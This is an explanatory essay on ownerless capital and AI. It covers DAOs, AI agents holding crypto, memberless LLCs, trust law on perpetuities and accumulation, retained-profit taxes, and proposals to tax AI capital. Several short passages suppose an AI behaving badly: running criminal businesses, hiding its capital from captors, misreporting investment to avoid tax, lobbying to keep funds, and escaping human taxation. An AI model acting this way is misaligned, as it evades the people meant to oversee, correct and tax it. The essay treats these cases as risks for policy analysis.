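The people who run a blockchain can also intervene. In 2016 an attacker took about a third of the roughly $150 million that investors had put into an early DAO. Most of the people running Ethereum, the blockchain the DAO used, then switched to new software that returned the money. They would be unlikely to repeat such an exceptional step for a small theft.

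### What DAOs own

DAO treasuries held roughly $20 billion in 2025, according to the tracking site DeepDAO. That figure overstates their wealth, because much of it is the DAOs' own tokens. Suppose a DAO has issued 1,000 tokens that trade at a dollar each. Its members hold 600, and its treasury holds the other 400 plus $300 in stablecoins. A tracking site would list the treasury at $700, but only the $300 is wealth in the ordinary sense, because the 400 tokens are like shares that a company has bought back and kept.

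Voting power in DAOs is usually concentrated. The analytics firm Chainalysis found in 2022 that in ten large DAOs, fewer than 1 percent of token holders had about 90 percent of the votes. These counts are rough, since one person can use many addresses and an exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers at one address. But the large holders are mostly founders, investment funds and exchanges, so DAOs have owners much as companies do.

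Those owners can also decide to pay themselves. For years, Uniswap, a DAO that runs a crypto trading system, passed none of its trading fees to its token holders. In December 2025 the holders voted to use part of the fees to retire tokens, which works much like a share buyback. They also destroyed 100 million treasury tokens, worth nearly $600 million at market prices, which shrank the reported treasury without costing the holders anything.

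Even if the whole $20 billion belonged to nobody, it would be tiny compared with the world's household wealth, very roughly $500 trillion. If it grew 3 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, it would take more than 180 years to reach 1 percent of the total.

Some smart contracts are beyond anyone's control. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where crypto came from, runs partly on contracts that its developers made impossible to change. In 2024 an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction those contracts as property, partly because nobody can own them. But the contracts return what each user deposited and keep no surplus, so they don't accumulate capital that nobody owns.

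### AI agents with money of their own

The best-known AI agents with wallets have more human help than their publicity suggests.

| Agent | Money | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal, a chatbot on X | $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in 2024, then donated tokens worth millions of dollars for a time | Its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet and screened its posts |
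| Freysa, a game in which players tried to talk an AI into releasing a prize | About $47,000 in November 2024 | Developers wrote the rules, players paid to send messages, and one of them won |
| AIXBT, a market commentator | Lost about $106,000 in March 2025 | An intruder got into the control panel that its operators used |

Truth Terminal became rich mainly because people sent it tokens and speculators pushed up the tokens' price. It did not earn profits from customers and reinvest them. Ayrey has set up a nonprofit to look after its assets until the law allows an AI to own them, so for now people control the money.

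Some developers have tried to give up control of their agents. In October 2024, Nous Research and Flashbots put the passwords to an AI's social media account and the key to its wallet inside sealed hardware, so that no person could use them for a limited period. This is better evidence of autonomy than a chatbot's claim to be independent. But people had written the agent's instructions, and they could switch off the machines it depended on.

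In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, software for agents that must earn enough to pay for their own computing or shut down. A person starts each agent, gives it its first instructions and normally supplies its first money, though Wen presented Automaton as AI that supports itself without a human. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, objected that agents running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly be called sovereign.

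An AI agent may find it harder to stay in business than to hold the key to its assets. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop in 2025, the shop lost about $200 of its initial $1,000 in roughly a month. A later trial with newer models went better, and AI has improved quickly since, so the early loss is weak evidence of what an agent could earn now. Still, no agent in these cases has lived off its own profits for years and invested the surplus.

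### A company with no members

A wallet lets software hold crypto, but software can own land or sign an enforceable contract only through a legal person. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) argues that American law already provides one in the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. His method has four steps.

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
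2. She adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program and its equipment to the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The company can still own property, make contracts and go to court, and the state can still seek to dissolve it. The program would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit may lose by default.

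The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects to the last step. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons," and he thinks courts would refuse to let a company continue without members. Bayern replies that this definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and that another section of the statute describes when a company may continue after its last member leaves. Virginia's law even provides for LLCs that begin with no members.

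It is less clear how long such a company could last. The uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws dissolves a company after 90 days without members. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, points out that the act does not list this rule among those an operating agreement cannot change, so a founder might be able to override it. Even so, Fagan thinks existing law probably prohibits companies without human managers.

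Bayern has other methods in case courts insist that an LLC have members. A founder could set up two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and resign from both. This resembles Iwai's ring of companies, except that no outside shareholders remain to collect the profits. Or she could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, and make any change depend on the approval of 990 of them. If she also paid 20 of them to promise always to vote no, at most 980 could vote yes. The company would have 1,000 human members, but none could direct it, and the agreement could deny them any profits.

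At least one of these methods might work somewhere, and Bayern thinks one willing state would be enough, because other states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. The bigger obstacle is that the founder has to give the company away, losing whatever it is worth. If she stays on as its only member, she can ordinarily rewrite the agreement and take the gains, so the company still has an owner.

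### Crime, secrecy and the Wyoming laws

Crime is one possible reason to set up a company that no human controls. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) expects legal entities without human controllers to prosper first in criminal and other antisocial business, because an algorithm is harder to catch than a person and impossible to imprison. A company would also give the algorithm an identity under which it could trade and build up wealth without revealing that it was software.

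LoPucki thinks governments would struggle to prevent this. He finds that algorithms can lawfully have sole control of most kinds of legal entity in most countries, although American corporations must have human directors. Entities can move easily between legal systems. Governments compete to register them, so a strict one would lose business. American states often don't know who controls the entities they register.

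Governments still know little about who controls companies. *How to Count AIs* notes that Wyoming asks a new LLC only for its name and the details of its registered agent, who receives its legal papers. A federal rule requiring companies to report their real owners now exempts companies created in the United States.

Someone who wants secrecy has a reason to hide her ownership of a company, but not to give it up. A criminal who sets up an AI business, for example, presumably wants the money. A company with a hidden owner looks the same from the outside as a company with none, so official records could not reliably show how much capital was ownerless.

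Wyoming has also written laws specifically for DAOs. Its 2021 law let them register as LLCs and allowed algorithms to manage them. As passed, it required that someone be able to update the smart contracts of an algorithm-run company, and it dissolved any DAO that approved no proposals and took no action for a year. An AI could easily avoid dissolution by staying active, but the update requirement left a way for people to regain control.

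A 2024 Wyoming law created a nonprofit legal form for DAOs, and Uniswap's token holders adopted the form in 2025. Such an association can run a business but cannot pay its profits as dividends, so it could retain nearly everything it earned. But it must have at least 100 members, so it is closer to a foundation controlled by its members than to an AI operating on its own.

### Companies that AI runs and people own

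*How to Count AIs* proposes a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp," which would be run by AI and owned by humans. A-corps would own property and be liable for harm in their own names, and their owners would have to register publicly. The paper predicts that the law will eventually have to require AI agents to act through A-corps when they do business with the public.

Each A-corp would have a digital key. An AI manager with the key could spend the company's money or sign contracts, and could give other systems narrower permissions, such as a right to make purchases of up to $100. Banks and customers would check each permission against a public register. Whatever anyone did with a valid permission would count legally as an act of the A-corp, so a manager that gave broad powers to an unreliable system could lose all the company's assets.

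According to the paper, selection among these companies would favour those with coherent goals, generally the goals of their top AI managers. An A-corp whose AI systems pursued conflicting goals would waste its resources, run out of money for computing and fail. Unlike Pueyo's selection for retained earnings, this selection would not depend on whether firms pay their owners.

The owner's rights create a problem for the proposal. Fines and damages are supposed to deter an AI manager because it needs the company's resources for its own goals. But the human owner can take those resources out as dividends, except for whatever she pays the AI as a salary.

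Suppose an A-corp with $1 million of capital earns 20 percent a year. Each year the owner withdraws and spends $180,000, leaving the AI $20,000 for its own purposes. If the AI invests its allowance at 20 percent, it will control more than $1 million of its own within 14 years. The A-corp still legally owns that money, so the owner could take it. If the AI expects her to, it has less reason to protect the company's money. If she makes a binding commitment never to take it, the AI has a fund that compounds without serving any human.

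The paper responds to the worry that A-corps would accumulate resources and leave humans with little power. It argues that without A-corps, the gains from automation may go to a few AI companies instead. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also keep AI out of critical industries or limit an A-corp's size until it has a good record.

These policies are reasonable, but they work only while people retain political power, and the worry is partly that people could lose it. The human owners are a more direct safeguard, provided they can still take the money out.

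### Giving up ownership to avoid tax

In a 2023 newspaper column, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested another reason to create ownerless AI. Someone could program an AI to serve them, "renounce ownership, and enjoy its services tax-free." AI agents might also create new agents without human instruction, and Cowen doubted that anyone would own those.

Tax avoidance could give ownerless capital the competitive advantage that is missing from earlier versions of the argument. A firm whose owner takes nothing out can grow as fast as an ownerless one, unless it pays more tax. Suppose two AI firms start at the same size, earn 10 percent a year before tax, and reinvest everything they have left. One has an owner and pays a quarter of its profit in tax, while the other has no owner and pays no tax. After 50 years, the ownerless firm is about 3.2 times as large.

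Fagan gives the example of two programs that prepare tax returns, only one of which is taxed. If customers don't care which they use, the untaxed program can charge less and take business from the other. This advantage depends on the authorities failing to collect tax from the AI itself. A law that taxed AI firms whether or not they had owners would remove the advantage, at least for firms the authorities could find.

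Renouncing ownership also does not necessarily take wealth away from humans. If the AI still cooks a person's meals and manages her affairs, she benefits from its capital even though nobody has legal title to it, but she can no longer sell it or leave it to her children. When she dies, the AI may have no one to serve, and if it then continues earning and reinvesting, its capital stops benefiting people at all.

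Fagan would prevent this by giving unowned AI an owner. If someone can trace an AI to its creator, the creator should own it and any agents it has made, just as the owner of a cow owns her calf. If a company's AI secretly set up a business, Fagan would give the company that business too, because the company would have less reason to develop such an AI if it could lose the profits.

If nobody can trace the AI, Fagan would generally let whoever first takes control of it keep it, as hunters may keep wild animals. An AI on a firm's private server would usually belong to the firm. On a large cloud service, anyone who could break the AI's encryption could claim it, although laws against hacking would have to change first. Fagan opposes automatic government ownership because a government without competitors would have little reason to hurry.

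Capture may cost more than the AI is worth. If catching a $1 million AI costs $1.2 million, nobody will try, but a $300,000 bounty would leave the captor with a gain of $100,000. Fagan suggests that governments or charities could pay such bounties, and also proposes using them against harmful AI that hides among ordinary internet traffic.

An unowned AI that saved its income would become more valuable to capture each year, which should lead more people to try. It could also spend more on hiding, and a skilled one might continue to evade them. But if someone caught it, all its capital would belong to a human again.

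## Legal limits on capital that perpetuates itself

Fagan's capture rules would apply once an AI had lost its owner. English and American judges and legislators have long taken a preventive approach to trusts, in which trustees hold property for the benefit of others. They have set deadlines by which the property must become available to living people.

Legal limits on tying up land had practical reasons. If nobody knows who will own a field, it is hard to sell, and a dead owner can't change instructions that have stopped making sense. The legal historian Brian Simpson argued that landowners should not tie up land for longer than they can reasonably foresee (cited in Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*).

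### The rule against perpetuities

English courts developed the rule against perpetuities at the end of the seventeenth century. It applies to gifts that depend on a future event. Such a gift vests when it is certain who is entitled to it. If it vests at all, it must do so no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift took effect (a "life in being"). A person could therefore provide for the relatives she knew and for the next generation until they came of age.

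The Ministry of Justice's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, official notes on the current English statute, gives two examples. In both, a man leaves money in his will, and a person called A is alive when the man dies.

- **A gift that passes.** The money goes to the first of A's children to reach 21. A can have no more children once dead, so any child who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of A's death.
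- **A gift that fails.** The money goes to the first of A's children to become a doctor, and none is a doctor yet. A might have a baby, die the next year, and leave a child who qualifies at 30. That would be too late, so the gift is void from the start.

Under the original rule, a gift failed if there was even a remote chance it would vest too late. England changed this in 1964, and many American states made similar reforms. Courts there now wait to see what happens, so the second gift fails only if no child qualifies in time.

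Once the period ends and all the beneficiaries are known, they can close the trust and divide the money, whatever its founder wanted. They can then spend the capital, though the rule doesn't require them to. Lawyers learned to postpone the end of the period for about a century by tying it to the lives of a large group of people, such as all the living descendants of Queen Victoria.

### Thellusson's will

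A trust can satisfy the rule against perpetuities and still pay nobody for decades if its trustees accumulate the income, adding it to the capital much as a firm retains its earnings. A separate body of law, which began with one man's will, limits this accumulation.

Peter Thellusson, a merchant, died in 1797 and left about £600,000. His will directed trustees to accumulate the income from most of it until the last of nine male descendants died. The money would then go to male heirs, so none of the nine would receive any of it (Sitkoff 2005, *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*). The family sued. The Lord Chancellor called the plan "unkind and illiberal" but upheld it in 1799, and the House of Lords affirmed the decision in 1805.

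One well-known estimate put the eventual fund at between £19 million and £38.4 million. According to the Ministry of Justice, people feared that such fortunes might compromise the nation's economic independence or even threaten the power of the Crown. In 1849 a Pennsylvania judge worried that a trust of this kind might "draw into its vortex all the property in the state," which is very close to the fear about ownerless firms.

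Parliament passed the Accumulations Act in 1800, before the House of Lords had ruled on Thellusson's will. The Act allowed trustees to accumulate income only for the founder's lifetime, for 21 years after the founder's death, or while certain beneficiaries were children. It did not apply to Thellusson's will, so his trust continued until 1856, when the last of the nine died. Another lawsuit followed over who the heirs were. After 59 years, the fund held less than £1 million.

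At 5 percent a year, £600,000 would have become £10.7 million in that time. The fund actually grew by less than 0.9 percent a year. Sitkoff notes that trusts carry extra fees, particularly under court supervision, and that the law long encouraged trustees to buy mortgages and bonds. He also argues that a trust can gain a disproportionate share of wealth only by outperforming all other investments, which he considers nearly impossible. But by the share equation, a fund that pays nothing out only has to match other investors' returns, because those investors consume, and Thellusson's trustees failed to match them.

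### Franklin's 200-year trusts

Benjamin Franklin tried something similar for charity. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young tradesmen at interest. Assuming a return of 5 percent a year, he expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century, when the city would spend most of it on public works. The rest would grow at the same rate for another hundred years to £4,061,000, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day.

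Boston's Benjamin Franklin fund held about $4.5 million in 1990 (Woltman 1990, *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*). Philadelphia's held about $2 million (Philanthropy Roundtable, *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*).

The lending business declined along with the apprenticeship system Franklin had known. Carosa (2017), in *Ben Franklin Trusts*, reports that good borrowers in Boston found cheaper loans elsewhere. Towards the end of the trust's first century, nearly nine in ten of the remaining borrowers failed to repay, and their guarantors had to pay instead. Boston stopped lending in 1886.

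Long accumulation has worked better in at least one case. In 1928 an anonymous donor gave £500,000 to Britain's National Fund, to grow until it could repay the entire national debt. By January 2022 it held about £600 million, according to Trusts and Estates' *What to do with £600 million*. The table compares these funds' yearly growth before inflation.

| Fund | Start | End | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
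| Thellusson, 1797–1856 | About £600,000 | Under £1 million | Under 0.9 percent |
| Franklin's Philadelphia fund, 1790–1907 | About $4,400 | $172,350 | 3.2 percent |
| What Philadelphia kept, 1907–1990 | About $39,000 | About $2 million | 4.8 percent |
| National Fund, 1928–2022 | £500,000 | About £600 million | 7.8 percent |

Philadelphia's fund came close to Franklin's 5 percent in its second period, though inflation offset much of the gain. The National Fund grew by about 3 percent a year after inflation. So the poor results of the older trusts are weak evidence about what a well-invested fund can do, and even weaker evidence about an AI firm, which pays no trustees and can invest in its own business.

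The National Fund still fell far short of its goal, because the debt grew about 340-fold over the same period. At those rates it would have needed about 600 more years. In 2018 the Attorney General asked the High Court to let the fund repay part of the debt instead (Ellison 2024, *The Curious Case of the National Fund*), and a judge agreed in 2022. The donor's plan ended because living officials had the power to change it.

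### Dynasty trusts and the American retreat

Most American states kept some version of the rule against perpetuities until a 1986 tax reform gave families a reason to want trusts that never ended. Families had been avoiding estate tax by leaving each generation only the income from a trust. Congress responded by taxing transfers that skip a generation, but it exempted the first $1 million from each donor. The exemption also covers all later growth on that money, for as long as state law allows the trust to last.

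Sitkoff and Schanzenbach cite a calculation of what avoiding the transfer tax could be worth, though they doubt its assumptions. At 5 percent a year after income tax, $1 million grows to $131.5 million in a century. If the transfer tax took 47 percent every 25 years, only $10.4 million would be left. Trustees' fees also reduce growth. In 2004 one large Chicago trust bank charged $28,500 a year on a $3 million trust, almost 1 percent. Even a fee of half a percent a year would reduce the $131.5 million to about $82 million.

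Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had abolished the rule against perpetuities before 1986. Delaware followed in 1995, and the official summary of its bill cited those states' competitive advantage in attracting trusts. By the end of 2004, twenty states allowed perpetual trusts, often called dynasty trusts, and the total has since reached nearly half the states, according to Sitkoff's *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection*. Some states kept a nominal limit, such as 360 years in Florida and, later, 1,000 years in Utah and Wyoming. Banks lobbied for the change because families usually appoint a trustee in the state whose law they want to use.

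Sitkoff and Schanzenbach estimated how much money moved from the reports that banks and trust companies filed with federal regulators from 1985 to 2003. They compared changes in trust assets in states that abolished the rule with changes over the same years in states that kept it, allowing for differences in income, population and other trust laws. Abolition raised a state's trust assets by about $6 billion, or 20 percent. Across 17 states this comes to roughly $100 billion, a tenth of all trust assets in the reports. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $11 billion to $200 billion. It also doesn't distinguish new trusts from old ones that moved.

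Among the states that abolished the rule, only those that did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere saw measurable gains. A companion study, *Perpetuities or Taxes?* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2006), found that abolition had brought states no extra trust business before the 1986 tax. It seems that few people were willing to pay to control their distant descendants, but many wanted to avoid tax. This lends some support to Cowen's suggestion that people might give up ownership of an AI to avoid tax.

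A dynasty trust holds capital for people, its beneficiaries, so the capital is not ownerless. The standard forms also let each generation decide whether to continue or end the trust. Dynasty trusts might even slow the fall in the human share of wealth if they lead rich families to consume less.

### England's 125-year limit

England kept the rule against perpetuities but simplified it. For most trusts created since April 2010, interests must vest within 125 years, whatever period the trust document gives. The same reform removed the limits on accumulation for private trusts, so their trustees may add income to capital for as long as the trust can last. Charitable trusts have no general deadline for vesting, but they can usually accumulate income for only 21 years.

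By the share equation, if households consume 3 percent of their wealth a year and earn the same return as the trusts, a private trust that paid nothing out for 125 years would grow more than 40-fold relative to household wealth. A charitable trust that stopped accumulating after 21 years would less than double on the same measure.

The Scottish Law Commission considered the same problem at about this time and proposed abolishing fixed limits for private trusts. It noted that South Africa had never had either rule and did not seem to have suffered. It thought the fear of vast estates that had prompted the 1800 Act was out of date, but worried that old instructions would fit new circumstances badly. It therefore proposed letting a court alter a trust's purposes after 25 years if circumstances had changed.

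For AI firms, the Commission's two concerns would probably swap in importance. Outdated instructions would be less of a problem because an AI can revise its plans as the world changes. The main reason for a limit would be the growth of capital beyond anyone's reach, which alarmed Parliament in 1800.

### Why companies fall outside these rules

A company can last forever and retain all its earnings without breaking the rule against perpetuities, because the rule applies to interests that have yet to vest. A company owns its property outright and its shareholders already own their shares, so it is settled who is entitled to what. In England, the rule now applies almost exclusively to interests under trusts.

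This makes sense for an ordinary company, whose living shareholders can elect new directors or vote to wind it up, but much less sense for a company without owners. English law generally does not allow trusts for a purpose that is neither charitable nor for the benefit of particular people. The few exceptions, such as trusts to maintain graves, must end within a life in being plus 21 years, or within 21 years if no such life is relevant. A trust for an AI's private project would therefore fail, but a company could carry on the same project.

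Governments have previously restricted organizations that could last indefinitely. In 1279 Edward I barred religious bodies from acquiring more land, partly because lords collected payments when a landholder died, which a monastery never did. In the early United States, legislatures often gave companies fixed lifespans. An 1811 New York law limited manufacturing companies to 20 years and $100,000 of capital.

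A comparable limit on ownerless companies would need different terms from a limit on trusts.

| | English trusts | Ownerless companies |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | When the trust takes effect | When the last human claim to profits or assets ends |
| Length | Usually 125 years | A fixed number of years, since there may be no human life to measure by |
| Who receives the property | The beneficiaries | A person or public body named in the law |
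| Transfers to a new entity | A new trust made under a limited power in an old one usually keeps the old starting date | The deadline would have to follow the assets |

The hardest part of such a law to write would be the definition of a human claim. Bayern's company with 1,000 powerless members would satisfy a law that required only human members, and two companies that own each other would satisfy one that required only an owner. A workable law would have to depend on whether some person could actually take the money out.

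Legislators could also limit accumulation without dissolving the company. Suppose an ownerless firm with $100 million earns 10 percent a year and may retain its profit for only 21 years. It would grow to $740 million and then have to pay out $74 million a year. Its capital would stop growing while capital held by others continued to grow. The firm could try to avoid this by calling its retained profit a reserve, so the law would have to limit the size of its reserves.

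Existing rules and proposals, such as the 90-day limit on LLCs without members, offer partial models for limiting capital that perpetuates itself. *How to Count AIs* suggests a size limit for AI-run companies, similar to the cap in New York's old law.

The history of dynasty trusts suggests that one country's deadline would be easy to escape if it applied only to companies registered there. Trust money moved easily between states because it was mostly stocks and bonds. An AI firm can register in another country almost as easily, but it can't move a data centre or a power station as quickly. The deadline would be harder to escape if it covered any ownerless company with property in the country, wherever the company was registered.

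## Taxes on retained profits and on AI capital

A time limit would let an ownerless firm keep all its profit until the limit arrived, while a tax on retained profit would take part of that profit every year. Several governments have tried such taxes, mostly to get companies to pay dividends or raise wages.

### How the tax changes a firm's choice

A firm has 100 dollars of profit left after ordinary taxes, and the government charges 20 percent on whatever the firm does not pay to its shareholders. If the firm keeps the 100 dollars, it can invest 80. If it pays the money out and the shareholders spend all of it on new shares, the firm can invest the full 100. But shareholders may owe tax on the dividends. If they owe 15 percent, they can put back 85 dollars, which is still better than 80. If they owe 40 percent, they can put back only 60, so they would rather the firm kept the profit and paid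 the tax.

An ownerless firm has no shareholders to pay, so it cannot avoid the tax by paying dividends. But two ownerless firms that held each other's shares might pass their profits back and forth as dividends, so the law would have to count only payments that end up with people.

Even a moderate tax could stop the human share of wealth from falling to zero. Suppose the government taxes the retained profit of ownerless firms at a rate *t* and gives the revenue to people, who add it to their wealth. With the return *r* and consumption rate *c* of the share equation, the firms' capital *A* then grows at the rate *r*(1 − *t*), and human wealth *H* at the rate *r* − *c* + *trA*/*H*. These rates are equal when the human share is

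$$h^* = \frac{t\,r}{c}$$

If *tr* is at least as large as *c*, the human share rises towards 100 percent. The table assumes that humans consume 3 percent of their wealth a year.

| Tax on ownerless firms' retained profit | Long-run human share, 5 percent return | Long-run human share, 10 percent return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10 percent | 17 percent | 33 percent |
| 20 percent | 33 percent | 67 percent |
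| 30 percent | 50 percent | Towards 100 percent |

A higher return helps humans here because it raises tax revenue while their consumption rate stays the same. Taxing the retained profit of human-owned firms as well would not change these figures, since it would only move money between people.

### The American tax of 1936

Franklin Roosevelt's advisers blamed the Depression partly on companies that had hoarded profits in the 1920s, and in 1932 they recommended a tax on retained profits. According to Bank's *Tax, Corporate Governance, and Norms*, Roosevelt took up the idea in 1936, when he needed another $620 million a year. In public he stressed fairness between different kinds of business owners and the need to stop rich people from sheltering income inside companies. He wanted the tax to replace the corporate income tax. The House of Representatives passed a version with rates up to 42.5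 percent, but the final law kept the corporate income tax and added a milder surtax on retained profits.

| Part of the year's income that a company retained | Surtax |
|---|---|
| First 10 percent | 7 percent |
| Next 10 percent | 12 percent |
| Next 20 percent | 17 percent |
| Next 20 percent | 22 percent |
| Everything above 60 percent | 27 percent |

A company that earned 100 dollars and retained 40 owed $5.30. If it retained everything, it owed $20.50.

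Dividends rose, and George Lent concluded in 1948 that the tax had increased them by a third. Some companies complained in letters to their shareholders that they were paying dividends only because of the tax. But companies also avoided some of the tax. Hubbard and Reiss (1989), in *Corporate Payouts and the Tax Price of Corporate Retentions*, found that companies shifted expenses and delayed recognising revenue, which lowered their taxable profit.

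Other companies paid the tax. An early version of a study by Charles Calomiris and Glenn Hubbard, which Bank cites, found that between 17 and 23 percent of small and medium-sized corporations paid at least 22 percent on the last dollar they retained, so they must have kept more than 40 percent of their income. The published version, *Internal Finance and Investment* (Calomiris and Hubbard 1995), treats the rate a company accepted as a measure of how much more outside money would have cost it. A company that gives up 22 cents to keep a dollar presumably expects to lose at least as much by raising the dollar from investors. The companies that paid high rates were also the ones whose investment rose and fell with their cash flow.

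This is some of the best evidence that retention can matter for growth. In the growth equation, these companies had a low *f* because outside money was expensive, so they depended on *b*. But companies also had other reasons to pay the tax. An owner in a high bracket who would have paid 60 percent tax on her dividends was better off if her company retained everything and paid 20.5 percent. Bank adds that some managers may have kept the money because shareholders were not watching them closely enough.

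Managers fought the tax from the start, and the recession of 1937 gave them a chance to defeat it. Senate investigators found that the National Association of Manufacturers had spent almost $1 million a year on its campaign. In 1938 Congress cut the rate to 2.5 percent and let the tax expire after 1939. Bank thinks the opposition was so fierce because the tax threatened directors' customary control over how much to pay out. An AI manager that wanted to keep capital inside its firm would have the same reason to lobby and would probably have more money to spend on it.

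### The tax that survived

The United States still has an older penalty, the accumulated earnings tax. It is a 20 percent tax on income that a company retains beyond the reasonable needs of its business, if it does so to spare its shareholders income tax. Most companies can accumulate $250,000 without justifying it.

Since 1984 the law has expressly covered companies with any number of shareholders, but it seldom affects large ones. A company can count expansion, acquisitions and repaying debt among its reasonable needs. Berkshire Hathaway held more than $350 billion in cash and short-term government debt in late 2025 and could plausibly say it was looking for companies to buy. It is also hard to show that a board was trying to reduce its shareholders' taxes when they include pension funds, foreigners and millions of savers in different tax brackets. Companies do not calculate the tax on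 their own returns, so the tax authority has to raise it in an audit.

An AI firm that always had another data centre to build could easily show a business need for retaining its profits. If the firm had no shareholders, the tax would make little sense, because retaining profits would not help any shareholder avoid income tax.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea introduced a tax on excess retained income in 2015. It covered companies with more than 50 billion won of equity, apart from small and medium-sized businesses, and members of the largest business groups. A company could choose between two formulas:

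- 10 percent of the amount by which investment, wage increases and dividends together fell short of 80 percent of its income
- 10 percent of the amount by which wage increases and dividends together fell short of 30 percent of its income

A company that earned 100, invested 40, raised its wage bill by 5 and paid dividends of 15 would owe 2 under the first formula and 1 under the second.

For 2015, companies reported about 101 trillion won of investment, 34 trillion of dividends and 5 trillion of wage increases. These totals don't measure the effect of the tax, since companies would have made most of the investment anyway. Dividends from companies on the main stock exchange rose from about 15 trillion won for 2014 to 19 trillion for 2015 and 21 trillion for 2016. They had also risen sharply in 2014, before the tax took effect but partly after the government announced it, so it is hard to tell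 how much of the rise the tax caused.

A company can cut a special dividend next year more easily than it can cut wages, so dividends were the natural way to satisfy the law. The government evidently thought too much of the money had gone to shareholders. It gave wage increases more weight and dividends less weight in the formulas. In 2018 it replaced the tax with a 20 percent version that no longer counted dividends, and from 2023 it applied the new tax only to the largest business groups. Its 2025 tax reform extended the tax to the end of 2028 and let companies count dividends again.

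Taiwan has taxed undistributed earnings since 1998. The rate was 10 percent for profits earned before 2018 and, as of 2026, is 5 percent for profits earned since then. Since 2019, companies have been able to exempt profit they spend on buildings, equipment or technology within three years, if they spend at least 1 million Taiwan dollars. The tax's effect on dividends, wages or investment is hard to isolate because Taiwan introduced it together with a credit that gave shareholders back the tax their company had paid, and cut the rate in the same reform that abolished the credit. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, still retained roughly three fifths of its 2024 profit.

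Both countries exempt much of the profit that companies invest in production. This makes sense if the concern is idle cash, but an ownerless firm that put all its profit into new machines could owe little or nothing. A government that wanted to slow such a firm would have to tax the investment that these laws encourage.

### Taxing AI capital as a harvest

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026) consider that kind of tax in *Public finance in the age of AI*, which divides the future into two stages. In the first, AI replaces most labour but humans still consume most of what the economy produces. They argue that governments that now depend on taxing wages should then turn to taxing consumption, which discourages investment less than taxing capital does. In the second stage, AI systems absorb a growing part of output for purposes other than human consumption, so a consumption tax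 no longer raises enough revenue.

Taxes on profit might not raise enough either. In a shorter article, *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note that AI companies that reinvest most of their surplus would report little taxable profit. American law already partly allows this. In 2025 Congress made permanent a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it, so a firm that earned 100 dollars and spent all of it on chips could report no taxable profit. Korinek and Lockwood therefore suggest taxing everything that autonomous AI systems accumulate.

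How much should a government take? If it takes too much now, there will be less capital to tax later, much as a forester who cuts too many trees has less timber in future. In the simplest version, AI capital *K* earns a constant return *r*, and people live on a yearly harvest, a fraction *τ* of the capital. The capital then grows at the rate *r* − *τ*. If people have logarithmic utility and discount the future at a rate *ρ*, their total satisfaction is

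$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,\ln(\tau K_t)\,dt = \frac{\ln(\tau K_0)}{\rho} + \frac{r-\tau}{\rho^2}$$

Raising *τ* slightly adds 1/(*ρτ*) through higher consumption at every date relative to capital, and subtracts 1/*ρ*² through slower growth. The two effects balance when *τ* = *ρ*, so the best yearly harvest is

$$C = \rho K$$

With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 4 percent, people should take 4 percent of the capital each year, whatever return it earns. A higher return will make people richer in the future, which is a reason to take more now, but it also makes waiting more rewarding, and these two effects cancel out.

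Korinek and Lockwood get almost the same answer in a model that moves in yearly steps. Their AI spends part of its output on its own goals, and the government taxes what remains, including the capital itself as well as the year's return. The best rate is

$$\tau^* = 1 - \beta$$

where *β* is people's discount factor. If *β* is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent. This may sound low beside an ordinary profit tax, but it applies to the whole stock. The table starts with 100 of AI capital.

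| Yearly return, after the AI's own spending | Harvest | Harvest as a share of that return | Growth of AI capital after the harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 4.12 | 137 percent | −1.1 percent |
| 5 percent | 4.20 | 84 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.80 | 24 percent | 15.2 percent |

If people dislike uneven consumption more than logarithmic utility implies, they want to enjoy some of the future abundance early, so the best rate does depend on the return. In Korinek and Lockwood's example with a 20 percent return, the best rate rises from 4 percent to about 11 percent, and the capital grows by about 7 percent a year instead of 15.

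The model assumes that the AI owns all the capital, so people never own any of it and consume the whole harvest. The two economists say this could represent AI systems that accumulate resources for their own goals, an industry owned by a few people who already have all they want to consume, or an AI that a government or nonprofit runs for human benefit. In the second case, the capital still has human owners.

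If people could own capital, the government would do better to let them invest part of the harvest than to let them spend all of it. By the formula for the long-run share, with *τ* in place of *tr*, a 4 percent harvest would gradually give humans nearly all the wealth if they consumed only 3 percent of their own wealth each year. They would also avoid losing the part of output that the AI spends on its own goals.

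In the model, the AI spends the same fraction of its output on its own goals however high the tax is, and it never hides or moves its capital. But the government can't tax spending on those goals, so a real AI would have an obvious reason to report investment in new computers as spending on its own projects. Human managers did much the same with their expenses in the 1930s.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on a draft of the paper, Weinzierl (2025) separates two versions of the second stage. He is less worried if humans still control AI. Most governments tax capital even though economic theory often implies they shouldn't, and he argues that these taxes help people accept the political and economic system as legitimate. In a very rich economy, some lost investment would be a small sacrifice for that legitimacy. But if humans do not control AI, he asks why AI would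 let them tax it.

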